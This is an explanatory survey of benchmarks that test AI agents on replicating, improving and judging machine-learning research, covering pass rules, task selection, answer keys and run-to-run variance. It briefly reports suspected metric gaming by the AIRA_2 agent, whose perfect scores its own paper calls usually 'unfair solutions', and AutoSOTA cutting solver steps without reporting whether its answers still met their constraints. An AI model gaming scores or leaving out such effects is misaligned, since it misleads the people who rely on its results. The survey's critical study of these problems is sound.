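A run passes if the final submission meets the requirement on every measure and every hidden workload. One of the tasks, SVG-EAR, comes from a paper on faster video generation. Models that generate video spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates every part of the video to every other part. The authors' method does this exactly for some blocks of the calculation and estimates the others from averages. It predicts where the estimates would be worst and spends its limited budget of exact calculation there. The builders deleted the code that computes the averages, chooses the blocks and combines the results. A submission must meet four requirements on every clip:

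| Measure | Requirement relative to the authors' code |
|---|---|
| Time to generate the clip | At most 0.96 times as long |
| PSNR (pixel-by-pixel similarity to the video that the full calculation gives) | Within 0.25 decibels |
| SSIM (similarity of local structure) | Within 0.01 |
| LPIPS (difference as a neural network perceives it) | Within 0.005 |

The time limit also prevents an agent from succeeding through memory alone. An agent that reproduced the published code perfectly would fail, because its version would take about as long as the original. Memory could still give the agent a good starting point, but it would have to improve on what it remembered.

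No agent passed this task. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a real change to the published method. Its program measured the error of the estimates every few steps on a small sample, instead of predicting it, and then used the smallest budget that kept the error below a limit. It also corrected a bias in the estimates that the authors had left in. It produced every clip faster than the published method did, and its videos were, on average, closer to the full calculation. It failed because image quality fell below the requirement on two clips.

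A submission can beat the authors' method on average and still fail. Suppose there are four clips, and the submission's PSNR is 0.2 decibels higher than the authors' on three of them and 0.3 lower on the fourth. Its average is 0.075 higher, so its combined score would be higher too, but the loss on the fourth clip exceeds the 0.25 decibel limit and the run fails. Most runs whose combined score beat the authors' missed at least one requirement. Some runs passed with a combined score no higher than the authors', because the quality requirements allow a small loss and each task's combined score has its own scale.

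Whether the strict rule is better depends on the use. An engineer who wants to replace the paper's code needs something that works on every clip, but a researcher might well publish GPT-6 Astra's idea and mention the two bad clips as a limitation. The pass rate therefore probably undercounts useful ideas.

Even under a demanding rule, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code in 58% of its runs, with one run per task. Every other agent did so in fewer than half, and no agent did so on 16 of the tasks. The gap between that 58% and ResearchGym's one win in 15 does not measure progress, because the tasks, rules and models all differ.

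A solution can also pass while being worse on something nobody measured. One task concerns a chip circuit that decides which waiting network packet to send next. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the highest speed and the highest combined score by moving all the circuit's counters from memory into faster registers. However, its circuit cannot handle queues as large as the published circuit was designed for. On the largest test, it was also the biggest of the three circuits that passed, but the grading program does not take size into account.

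Of the 48 tasks in FrontierCS 2, nine are in machine learning and six concern systems for running it. The other 33 belong to 11 fields, including databases, cryptography, programming languages and robotics. (One cryptography task is an original challenge and was not built from a paper's code.) Many tasks reward making a known calculation faster, which suits agents that can test hundreds of small changes. The 58% is therefore a result about computer science in general, not a pass rate for AI research.

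### Supplying the best method, or no code at all

A model may remember a published method even after a benchmark removes it. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent the best method they could reproduce. The agent gains little by remembering a method it already has, so a higher score should mean that it found something better.

MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may edit only one component of a system, such as the training objective or the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. The editable part is just large enough to hold every baseline, and each baseline was checked to reach its published performance when rewritten inside it. MLS-Bench also fixes general options such as the length of training, and caps the model's size where an agent could otherwise win by enlarging it. In an experiment without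 the cap, some agents beat the best baseline by enlarging the model. Each method must also work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and a high score in one cannot make up for failure in another.

The agents could take 20 actions and run three tests per task. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, the best human methods averaged 42.6. (A single method that was best on everything would usually score 50, but often different methods lead on different measures.)

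| Agent | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

These results are from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best human methods on average in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization. The limit of three tests is also low for any researcher, human or AI.

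Giving agents more control over their experiments did not always help. On five tasks that involve training language models, Lyu and colleagues let the agents divide a fixed amount of computing among small and large trial runs, as researchers at AI companies have to. Only GPT-5.4 did better this way than with three full-sized tests, and the other four agents did worse. Giving agents web search or detailed explanations of the baselines improved results only modestly, no more than ordinary rounds of revision did.

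*AIRS-Bench* (2026), from a team at Meta, gives agents the least help, with no starting code. Its 20 tasks come from machine-learning papers that reported the best results on their problems. The agent receives a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. It then has 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor to train a model and write its predictions to a file, which the builders score against hidden answers. A score of 1 matches the best published result, and 0 is the worst result of any agent tested. The scale is not linear in accuracy, so 0.7 does not mean 70% of the published performance.

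In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent average. Their agent, built on the small open model Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.684 over ten runs per task. The average rose to 0.711 when the agent proposed 15 changes at each step and a language model chose which one to run. It rose to 0.729 when the language model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Together, the two versions set new best results on two of the 20 tasks. The agent stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from choosing experiments better. Most agents in MLS-Bench lacked this skill when they had to allocate their own compute.

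Other agents have beaten published results on AIRS-Bench by wide margins, but some of those wins are suspect. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that averaged 0.231 on a code-generation task, against a best published score of 0.187. On a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, it averaged 99.5% against a published 96.2%, with at least one perfect run. The paper warns that perfect scores are "usually due to unfair solutions". Because agents start without code and can use any method, the final score is the only evidence of how good their work was.

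### ScientistTwo's 86 wins out of 107

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim of this kind, about a system rather than a benchmark. The system, built mainly at Google, is a set of cooperating agents that produces a new method and a complete paper about it. The team reports that it beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems (80.4%), with an average improvement of 25.2%. These figures are far higher than any benchmark result above, so it matters what the system started with, who chose the problems and how the team measured improvement.

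The paper describes the input as a scientific problem set by a human. In the tests, each problem came from an accepted paper, and the system received the published method and its code with nothing removed. ScientistTwo began by listing the method's weaknesses. For a paper on recognising unfamiliar images, it wrote that the method weighted each layer of a neural network by how much the layer's output varied, regardless of whether that variation helped to tell the categories apart. It then proposed fixes, tried them on part of the data and ran the promising ones on all of it. The task resembles writing a follow-up paper. It is harder than ResearchGym in that the system has to beat the best method and not only the baselines, but easier in that it can build on that method.

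The problems came from 38 NeurIPS 2025 papers, five ICLR 2026 papers and 64 ICML 2026 spotlights. Nam and colleagues took the NeurIPS and ICLR papers from the test set of AutoSOTA, an earlier system that adjusts published code to improve a score. They chose the ICML spotlights with AutoSOTA's selection rules, which require reproducible results, among other things. This sensibly avoids wasting effort on broken code, but it also means the 80.4% applies to papers whose code works and whose results are numbers that an agent can try to raise.

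To judge whether an idea was an improvement, a language model compared its results with the published ones and accepted the idea, rejected it or sent it back for more engineering. To calculate the size of the gains, the team had Gemini 3.6 Flash read the main results tables ten times and averaged its answers. The average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a few large improvements account for much of the average. Both figures leave out the 21 problems on which the system failed.

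The standard for a win was also looser than in FrontierCS 2. One of the successes that Nam and colleagues present in detail is a forecasting method tested on seven datasets with two measures of error. It lowered the average error by 2.5% on one measure and 0.2% on the other, but it did worse than the published method in three of the 14 comparisons, including both on electricity use. Conference reviewers would often accept that as an improvement, since few new methods do better in every comparison, but it would have failed under a rule that required a win on every measure and dataset.

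Picking the idea with the best results also tends to inflate the reported gains. The system tried up to eight ideas per problem, ran the promising ones on the full benchmark and kept the best performer for the paper. When several ideas are about equally good, the one that scores highest usually does so partly by luck. FrontierCS 2 guards against this by scoring the final choice on cases the agent has not seen.

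The scores seem to be real, since the team audited the 49 successful ICML papers and reproduced every claimed score by rerunning the code. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of the system's papers with the accepted ones and rated them equal overall, though the human papers scored slightly higher on the soundness of the method. Each problem took an average of about two and a half days and $3,765, far more than the three tests in MLS-Bench or the $10 in ResearchGym. This larger effort may explain much of the difference in success.

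A published method may also be easier to beat than it sounds. After ScientistTwo improved one paper's text-processing method by 10.9%, the team gave it the improved version as a new starting point, and it gained another 9.6%, then 8.2%. The original paper left room for improvement because researchers usually stop when they have enough to publish.

| | Published method | Starting code | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
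| ResearchGym | Removed | Yes | Strongest baseline, with the published score for comparison |
| FrontierCS 2 | Removed | Yes | Authors' code, on every measure and workload |
| MLS-Bench | Supplied where reproducible | Yes | Best human method, across several settings |
| AIRS-Bench | Not supplied | No | Best published score |
| ScientistTwo | Supplied | Yes | Published results, as compared by a language model |

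### Is tuning research?

Inferring research ability from a score assumes that the tasks require research and not only engineering. This assumption is hard to assess when an agent beats the published results by tuning a known technique, without adding a new idea.

Two automated systems reached opposite conclusions about whether they had improved on the same published method for classifying medical time series. AutoSOTA enlarged the published network and added label smoothing, a standard technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. Accuracy rose by 4.45%, and AutoSOTA counted this as a success. ScientistTwo designed a new component for the network and beat the published method on five of six measures. It then removed parts of its method one at a time and found that most of the gain came from label smoothing and another standard training technique, not the new component, so it rejected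 its own result. By AutoSOTA's standard, ScientistTwo would have had 87 wins.

The case for calling this research is that much published work is like it. Mang and colleagues write that in much of computer science, a researcher inherits a working codebase, changes one component, tests it on the workloads the paper used and compares it with the paper's own code. Published gains are also often small. In the first three ResearchGym tasks, the published methods beat the strongest baselines by between 1.3 and 2.7 points, and conferences singled those papers out for distinction. Researchers can also learn from careful tuning. If a properly tuned old method matches a new one, the new method was not the advance its authors believed.

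There is also no sharp line between a setting and a method, and the same edit can be tuning in one task and a contribution in another. Lyu and colleagues lock the number of training rounds because it is a general setting. But in a task about optimizers, they let the agent change the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps over the course of training, because the schedule is part of the method in that task.

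However, the agent is given the problem, the measure of success and working code. It then has to search for changes that raise the score, and a program can do some of that without understanding the problem. The published papers that gained one or two points also offered an idea that others could use elsewhere and evidence that the idea caused the gain, while a tuned configuration may offer neither.

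A search guided by one number can also make a method worse in ways the number does not measure. Nam and colleagues give an example from AutoSOTA's changes to a method for solving problems with strict constraints. AutoSOTA cut the number of solving steps from 50 to 10, which reduced the running time by 16.7%. Those steps keep the answers within the constraints, and AutoSOTA did not report whether the answers still met them, which a researcher who understood the method would have checked. Nam and colleagues are describing a rival system, but their objection is easy to understand from the change itself.

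The case against the premise as stated is stronger. Tuning is a useful part of research, but a task demands research only if tuning alone cannot pass it, and few benchmark builders have tested whether it can. Lyu and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran the same agents with two sets of instructions, one asking for a new method and the other for the best engineering. The two strongest agents did about equally well with both, and the weaker ones did better with the engineering instructions. Asking for a new method therefore did not raise scores, even on a benchmark designed to reward invention. Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined parts of the supplied baselines and presented the result as new. New components were rare and usually came with no explanation of why they should help.

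Some agents have real ideas, but a pass rate does not distinguish these ideas from tuning. One FrontierCS 2 task involves looking up a database entry without letting the server learn which one it was. In the published method, every reply includes one extra value for each group of entries. The client needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal an earlier lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to recover from the failure of two disks. The client can work out the value it needs from the checksums, so every reply is shorter and the server still learns nothing. Recognizing that this old technique applied here was a good research idea.

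Most agents passed that task, but this run saved far more data than any other that passed. Its pass still counted the same as the others, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher combined score while saving far less. Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only because they read the code.

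## Predicting results and judging research ideas

Prediction and judging tasks are cheaper to run than replication and withheld-method tasks because the model doesn't have to run experiments. Benchmark builders typically take a finished paper, hide an outcome and ask a model to guess it. The outcome may be a measured result, such as which of two methods did better, or something that happened afterwards, such as how often other researchers cited the paper. Researchers make guesses like these all the time because they can't try every idea.

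### From a paper to a question

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers on machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and robotics. One example compares two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a language model to give answers that its developers trained it to refuse.

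To make such an item, Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracts the research goal (a high attack success rate on three benchmarks), the competing methods and their scores from the paper. It then describes each method without giving the results. The team pairs two methods only if both were tested in the same paper, because settings may differ between papers. The correct answer is the method that wins on more of the benchmarks. The team drops ties and any pair compared on fewer than three benchmarks.

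Suppose the paper reported these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 62% | 71% | 40% |
| Idea B | 60% | 69% | 58% |

The model receives the goal and the two descriptions but not this table. The correct answer is A, which scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, although B has the higher average (62% against 58%). Even with measured results, which idea is better depends on how the results are combined.

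Extraction errors can also put wrong answers in the answer key. The most common error was confusing whether a higher or lower score is better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in a paper about defences. Sixteen students checked the test items against the papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

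### How well models and experts predict

Off-the-shelf models did poorly. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with a tool that searched for related papers, and 77% after further training on 6,000 older pairs. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after the model's training cutoff.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model that flipped a coin for each answer would score only 25% under their scoring method. Models often change their answer when the two ideas swap places, so the team asked each question in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that always chose the first idea would score zero. One that changed its answer on 30% of pairs and was right on three-quarters of the others would score about 52%. GPT-4.1's 51.9% could therefore reflect some real knowledge combined with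 inconsistent answers.

For a human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers spending about nine minutes each on every pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% (22 pairs), while the trained system scored 64.4% (29 pairs). When the team kept only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the humans reached 60% (27 pairs), although selecting them after seeing their scores inflates that result. The experts also answered each question only once, so the rule about swapped orders did not apply to them. Experts seem to find this task very hard, but the size of the system's lead is much less certain.

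The team also tested the system on unpublished ideas, each of which had taken researchers an average of 103 hours to carry out. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea or its baseline would do better in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), which is too small a sample to rule out luck.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found a similar effect of training. It took the outcomes from public leaderboards, and its small fine-tuned models did at least as well as frontier models. Models can seemingly learn this ability from past results, but a model trained on thousands of such pairs of ideas may also learn patterns that have little to do with research.

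### Shortcuts in the wording

Researchers seldom publish a method that loses to its baselines, so when the two ideas being compared come from one paper, the researchers' own method probably won. Researchers also tend to describe their own method at length and dismiss the others in a few lines. A model that learned to pick the fuller description could score well without assessing either idea.

Wen and colleagues tried to remove this clue. They summarised each baseline from the paper that had introduced it, put every description in the same format and stripped out dates. They then split the test set to check for remaining shortcuts. The system was about as accurate on pairs where the older idea won as on pairs where the newer one did, which suggests it was not simply favouring newer ideas. It did slightly favour longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas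 had little effect on its accuracy, but this is a weak test because the training descriptions presumably contained no such names, so the system could not have learned to associate them with winning ideas.

To search more widely, the team had a language model compare ideas the system preferred with those it rejected and suggest how they differed. This produced 289 usable features, such as heavier mathematics. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% of pairs where it pointed to the loser. A system that relied entirely on one feature would have scored 100% and 0%, so no single feature explains the system's 77% accuracy.

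The remaining gap of 13 points may be partly due to harder cases, because anyone would find it harder to predict that an elaborate idea will lose to a plain one. But each split tests only one feature, and a trained model can combine many weak clues. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they point out that GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7% after training on the same pairs, which suggests that there is no easy shortcut to learn. Hiding the research goal would be a more direct check, because a model that understands the ideas should do worse when it doesn't know what they are for.

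### Forecasting what the field does next

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks about four areas of AI, including agents and image generation. The model can consult a collection of papers published before a cutoff date, and papers published after that date determine the correct answers. In each task, the model must say which direction will gain momentum, identify a bottleneck, rank research plans or choose a conference for a project.

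GLM-4.6 in an agent scaffold had the highest average agreement with that answer, 0.657 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the scaffold or the papers, it scored 0.586, and the scaffolds helped the other models less. These numbers are hard to interpret without a human score or a chance level to compare them with. The tasks on future directions list an average of more than four acceptable alternatives to the main answer, so a random answer would often earn credit.

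Agents gave well-supported reasons for wrong forecasts. One agent ranked work on evaluating embodied systems (such as robots) last because the tools were immature. It scored 0.892 for tracing its reasoning to evidence but 0.200 for its forecast, because the answer key made that work the top priority. Immature tools are a sensible reason for a team to wait, so the low score is clearer evidence of a wrong forecast than of a bad decision.

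*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used several signals, including citation counts, conference awards and researchers' later publications. The paper reports more than 30,000 instances, but its list of tasks adds up to 1,122 questions, so the larger figure presumably counts repeated runs by different models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 55.8%, when it could take 50 steps, but scored 27.2% with 15. Much of the benefit of using tools came from questions about professors, such as which of several anonymous papers a given professor wrote. An agent can answer those by searching the professor's earlier work, without judging any idea.

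The award questions are closer to judging ideas. The model reads a paper's title, abstract and author list and chooses one of four tiers, from acceptance in a secondary publication to best paper. On 122 papers from 2025, the best of 11 models was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 25% for picking a tier at random. One model scored 0%, probably because it ran out of steps before answering. More than a quarter of the agent runs that the team examined ended that way.

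For the citation questions, the team counted citations only months after publication, and the models could see who wrote each paper. Favouring famous authors is a reasonable way to predict citations, but it is a shortcut if the results are taken to show that models can recognise good ideas. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) found that frontier models were bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, but suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure of research taste.

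### Experts' preferences as the answer key

Some research has no numerical result to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, much of which concerns risks from future systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the test, which does not draw on published papers. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

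When two researchers each preferred one of two proposals, their first scores favored the same one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sometimes one of them had misread the text, but more often they expected different experimental results or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. They had also worked quickly, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals.

To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion matched the answer key 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human performance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were within the range of chance, which is 50%. Baig and colleagues think the 77% is slightly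 low, because two people may use the same scale differently. But they also chose filters that raised agreement in these same data, which would push the estimate up.

Fable 5 scored 48% at its low reasoning effort setting and 60% at its maximum. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The low scores don't mean that models have no research judgement, because one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels and a model with different but defensible views would lose marks. But some errors were clearly the models' own. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on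 the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. When the team supplied examples of earlier judgements, models often just checked which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### When the answer keys disagree

A test of research judgement can use measured results, citation counts, acceptance decisions or expert preferences as its answer key. The evidence shows that these often give different answers, so it matters which one a benchmark builder chooses.

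*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier research in which experts read proposals without knowing their source and rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The model's advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. In Wen and colleagues' study, experts predicted results no better than chance and were often misled by mathematical complexity.

Acceptance depends partly on which reviewers a paper gets. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' comments to label 1,099 real proposals and added separate expert judgements for 327 of them. A reviewer who calls a method sound is not predicting that it will beat a baseline, and a sound experiment may well show that an idea fails. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists' ratings of an unchanged idea drifted when they rated it again, although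 the qualities they cared about stayed the same.

Kanke's own experiment lets readers compare several keys on the same ideas. Six models each received seven NLP papers from August and September 2026. Working alone and as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a threshold for each result in advance, estimated the chance of meeting it and ranked the five experiments. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three language models rated the experiments' value.

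GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. But only 25% of their sound experiments met the thresholds, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The raters also recommended a larger study more often for the Claude models' experiments. Which pair of models has better judgement therefore depends on the key used to score the experiments.

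This is partly because the two OpenAI models set stricter thresholds. In one case, four agents proposed nearly the same test and got results that supported the same hypothesis. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

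| Benchmark | Items | Answer key | Score | Chance | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1,585 pairs of published ideas | Measured results | 77% | 25% to 50%, depending on how the model guesses | 48.9% on 45 pairs, where the system scored 64.4% |
| ForeSci | 500 tasks from AI papers | Later papers | 0.657 out of 1 | No simple level | None |
| Proof of Time | 1,122 questions on papers, researchers and leaderboards | Citations, awards and other later outcomes | 55.8% overall, 33.6% on new awards | Varies by task, 25% on awards | None |
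| TASTE | 92 pairs of model-written proposals | Experts' labels | 60% | 50% | 77% (estimate) |
| rTaste | 415 experiments proposed from seven papers | Value as rated by models | 38% of first choices, averaged over agents | 20% | None |

The 77% in the first row and the 60% for TASTE therefore measure different abilities. Wen and colleagues' system learned to predict which published method scores higher, and nobody should expect that skill to carry over to judging which safety problem matters most.

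### Choosing an idea and producing one

Most of these tests supply the ideas, and coming up with good ones is a different skill. Choosing well can still help an agent if some of its own ideas work. Suppose 20% of its ideas work and it can test only one. If it thinks of two and picks at random, it succeeds 20% of the time. If it picks the better idea in 77% of the pairs where only one works, its success rate rises to about 29%.

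There is some evidence of such a benefit. Foster and colleagues' agent scored higher on AIRS-Bench when a language model chose which of its proposed changes to run. Mule and colleagues also suggest using their predictor to shortlist ideas, but say they have not yet measured how much this would help. In one respect, the pairs in these benchmarks are also easier to judge than an agent's own ideas, because someone had already found both ideas in each pair good enough to build and publish.

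Kanke measured separately how well agents produced experiments and how well they chose among them, and the agents were better at producing them. Raters judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. An agent's first choice was the experiment that raters valued most in 38% of cases, versus 20% for a random pick. But agents tended to rank their experiments in the order they had written them, and always choosing the first one written would have done about as well. The agents' advantage over that rule was 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −8 to 15.

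The agents' forecasts were better than their rankings. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that used only how often experiments on the other papers met their thresholds. However, a new copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as accurately as the agent that had designed them. Language models produced all the ratings, and Kanke has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether researchers would rank their own ideas any better.

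The alternative is to have models produce ideas and check them against what researchers later did. A reader commenting on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposed testing a model whose training ended just after the release of DiffPure, a defence against manipulated images. Evaluators would ask the model how to defeat DiffPure and compare its answer with DiffAttack, the method that later succeeded.

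In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models in 624 rounds across 52 research topics. In each round, a model read the literature up to a cutoff date and proposed up to five ideas, and a language model judged whether later papers had pursued them. The older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. A separate assessment found that Qwen2.5's ideas were broader, and broad ideas are easier to match to later papers. Li and colleagues could not establish how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from this breadth.

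## Which papers become tasks, and how many are enough

Inferring research ability from a benchmark score assumes that the source papers represent AI research and that there are enough of them. If the papers all come from one part of the field, adding more of them makes the score more precise but no more informative about the other parts. A good score on a few papers may be luck, even if those papers are typical.

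### From 1,387 papers to five

Garikaparthi and colleagues kept only five of 1,387 candidate papers for ResearchGym tasks. GPT-5 read each candidate and filled in a form that recorded, among other things, whether the evaluation was objective, whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. The team checked 100 of these forms by hand, filtered the papers automatically, and then read those that remained.

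| Stage | Papers left | Main reasons for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent 2025 papers | 1,387 | |
| Automatic filter | 90 | Theory, surveys and analysis; no public code or data; more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory |
| Human selection | 5 | Training that takes days; restricted or very large datasets; results tied to particular hardware; heavy use of paid closed models; little room for improvement |

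Most of the late exclusions were for practical reasons. One paper, on adapting a model while it is in use, had an objective evaluation and needed little memory, but its results were speed and memory use on one small Nvidia computer, so the baselines' scores would have been wrong on any other machine. Another paper needed 7-billion-parameter language models, which did not fit in the memory allowed, and compressing them would have changed the baselines. Models of that size are small by current standards, so this limit rules out most research on training language models.

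The team also dropped some papers that had beaten their baselines by only a point or two, since a small gain makes it hard to tell agents apart. It cannot have applied this rule strictly, because two of the five papers it kept gained 1.3 and 1.4 points on their primary sub-task.

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues also excluded theory, but their other criteria differed. They allowed any experiment that runs on a single machine. They dropped papers that depend on closed models such as GPT-4, need new data from human participants, mainly present a software tool, or describe the method in too little detail to replicate. They then picked at random from the papers that passed and read them to check for remaining problems. Because they chose at random, their sample is more likely than ResearchGym's five papers to represent the papers that pass the filters.

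Two of PaperBench's filters depend more on a paper's authors than on its research. Starace and colleagues excluded a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial laboratories or certain countries. They also needed an author's help with each rubric, and 20 of the 42 authors they approached agreed. Authors whose experiments are in good order may be more willing to volunteer for weeks of correspondence about them, and nobody knows how the other 22 papers would have compared.

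Builders may also choose papers they know well. FrontierCS 2, the benchmark in which agents must beat the original papers' code, includes at least five tasks from three papers that members of the benchmark team co-wrote, including the video-generation task that no agent passed. The team presumably understands this code better than anyone, which helps it design careful tasks, but choosing papers this way doesn't produce a representative sample.

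### What the filters leave out

Theory is the clearest omission. Garikaparthi and colleagues exclude it because judging a proof or an analysis often takes an expert and does not scale. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether an agent is much better or much worse at theory than at experiments.

These benchmarks also leave out large-scale training and most of the work that AI companies never publish. This matters if the companies use benchmark scores in their safety frameworks, which are concerned with AI that could speed up AI development. Much of that development consists of large training runs inside companies. An agent's results on experiments that fit on one machine may not carry over to these runs, because it can retry a small experiment many times but may get only one attempt at a large run.

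Failed projects are missing from these benchmarks because researchers seldom publish them. This survivorship bias can make the tasks easier, on average, than the problems researchers attempt. Suppose researchers take up 100 problems, half of them tractable and half hard. They succeed on 60% of the tractable problems and 10% of the hard ones, and publish 30 + 5 = 35 papers. Hard problems make up half of those attempted but only a seventh of those available to a benchmark. An agent that solves half of the tractable problems and 5% of the hard ones would score about 44% on the published problems and 27.5% on all 100. The gap would be smaller if agents and people found different problems hard.

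Some filters make the benchmark harder for the agent. Prominent papers may set a higher standard than ordinary ones, and a ban on experiments with closed models removes some work that an agent could easily run. The net effect of the filters could be to raise or lower scores, so nobody can correct for it.

### How far acceptance depends on the reviewers

Conferences also select papers before benchmark builders do. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that leading conferences give awards to only the top 1% to 5% of submissions, and they treat an award as a sign of novelty and importance. Two experiments at NeurIPS tested how much selection decisions depend on who reviews the paper.

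In 2014, the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, write in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the result surprised some researchers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They gave each duplicated paper two sets of reviewers and two area chairs, who did not know about the duplication.

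| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, if both committees had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 | |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore change if the conference ran its review again, but selection is still far from random. In 2021, a paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

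The committees agreed least on orals and spotlights, the papers that benchmarks favour. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The other committee rejected 26 of these 54 choices, or 48%, compared with 51% for posters. In this small sample, an oral or spotlight was hardly better than a poster as a sign that a second committee would accept the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the chairs choose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a score.

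Later estimates rely on public reviews instead of duplicate committees. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees. With three reviewers each, the simulated committees disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a model to the ratings that ICLR reviewers gave before authors replied, then simulates the conference with different sets of reviewers, each accepting 32% of papers. Of the papers one set accepted, another set also accepted 56% in 2023, 54% in 2025 and 47% in 2027. Random choice would give 32%.

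Over those years, the number of reviewed papers at ICLR grew from 4,833 to 40,458. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of the latest drop to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. Through 2025, by contrast, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers stood out and more bunched near the cutoff. The percentages come from simulations that leave out what reviewers learn from authors' replies.

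Randomness in reviewing does not favour one kind of paper, so it should not bias benchmark scores. But it weakens claims about rank, because an agent that beats the method in a spotlight paper has beaten a competent published result that may not be among the best of its year.

### Papers, runs and scaffolds

Even with a fair selection of papers, a score depends partly on chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes testing an agent as two random draws, first a task from a population of tasks and then a run on that task. Repeating runs on the same task reduces only the uncertainty from the second draw.

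The same agent can score very differently from one run to the next. On ResearchGym's task of learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy in three runs was 80%, but its average was 31%, with a standard deviation of 37 points. On one PaperBench paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13%, 10% and 36%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and found that an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the generated text, and the small early differences grew into different strategies.

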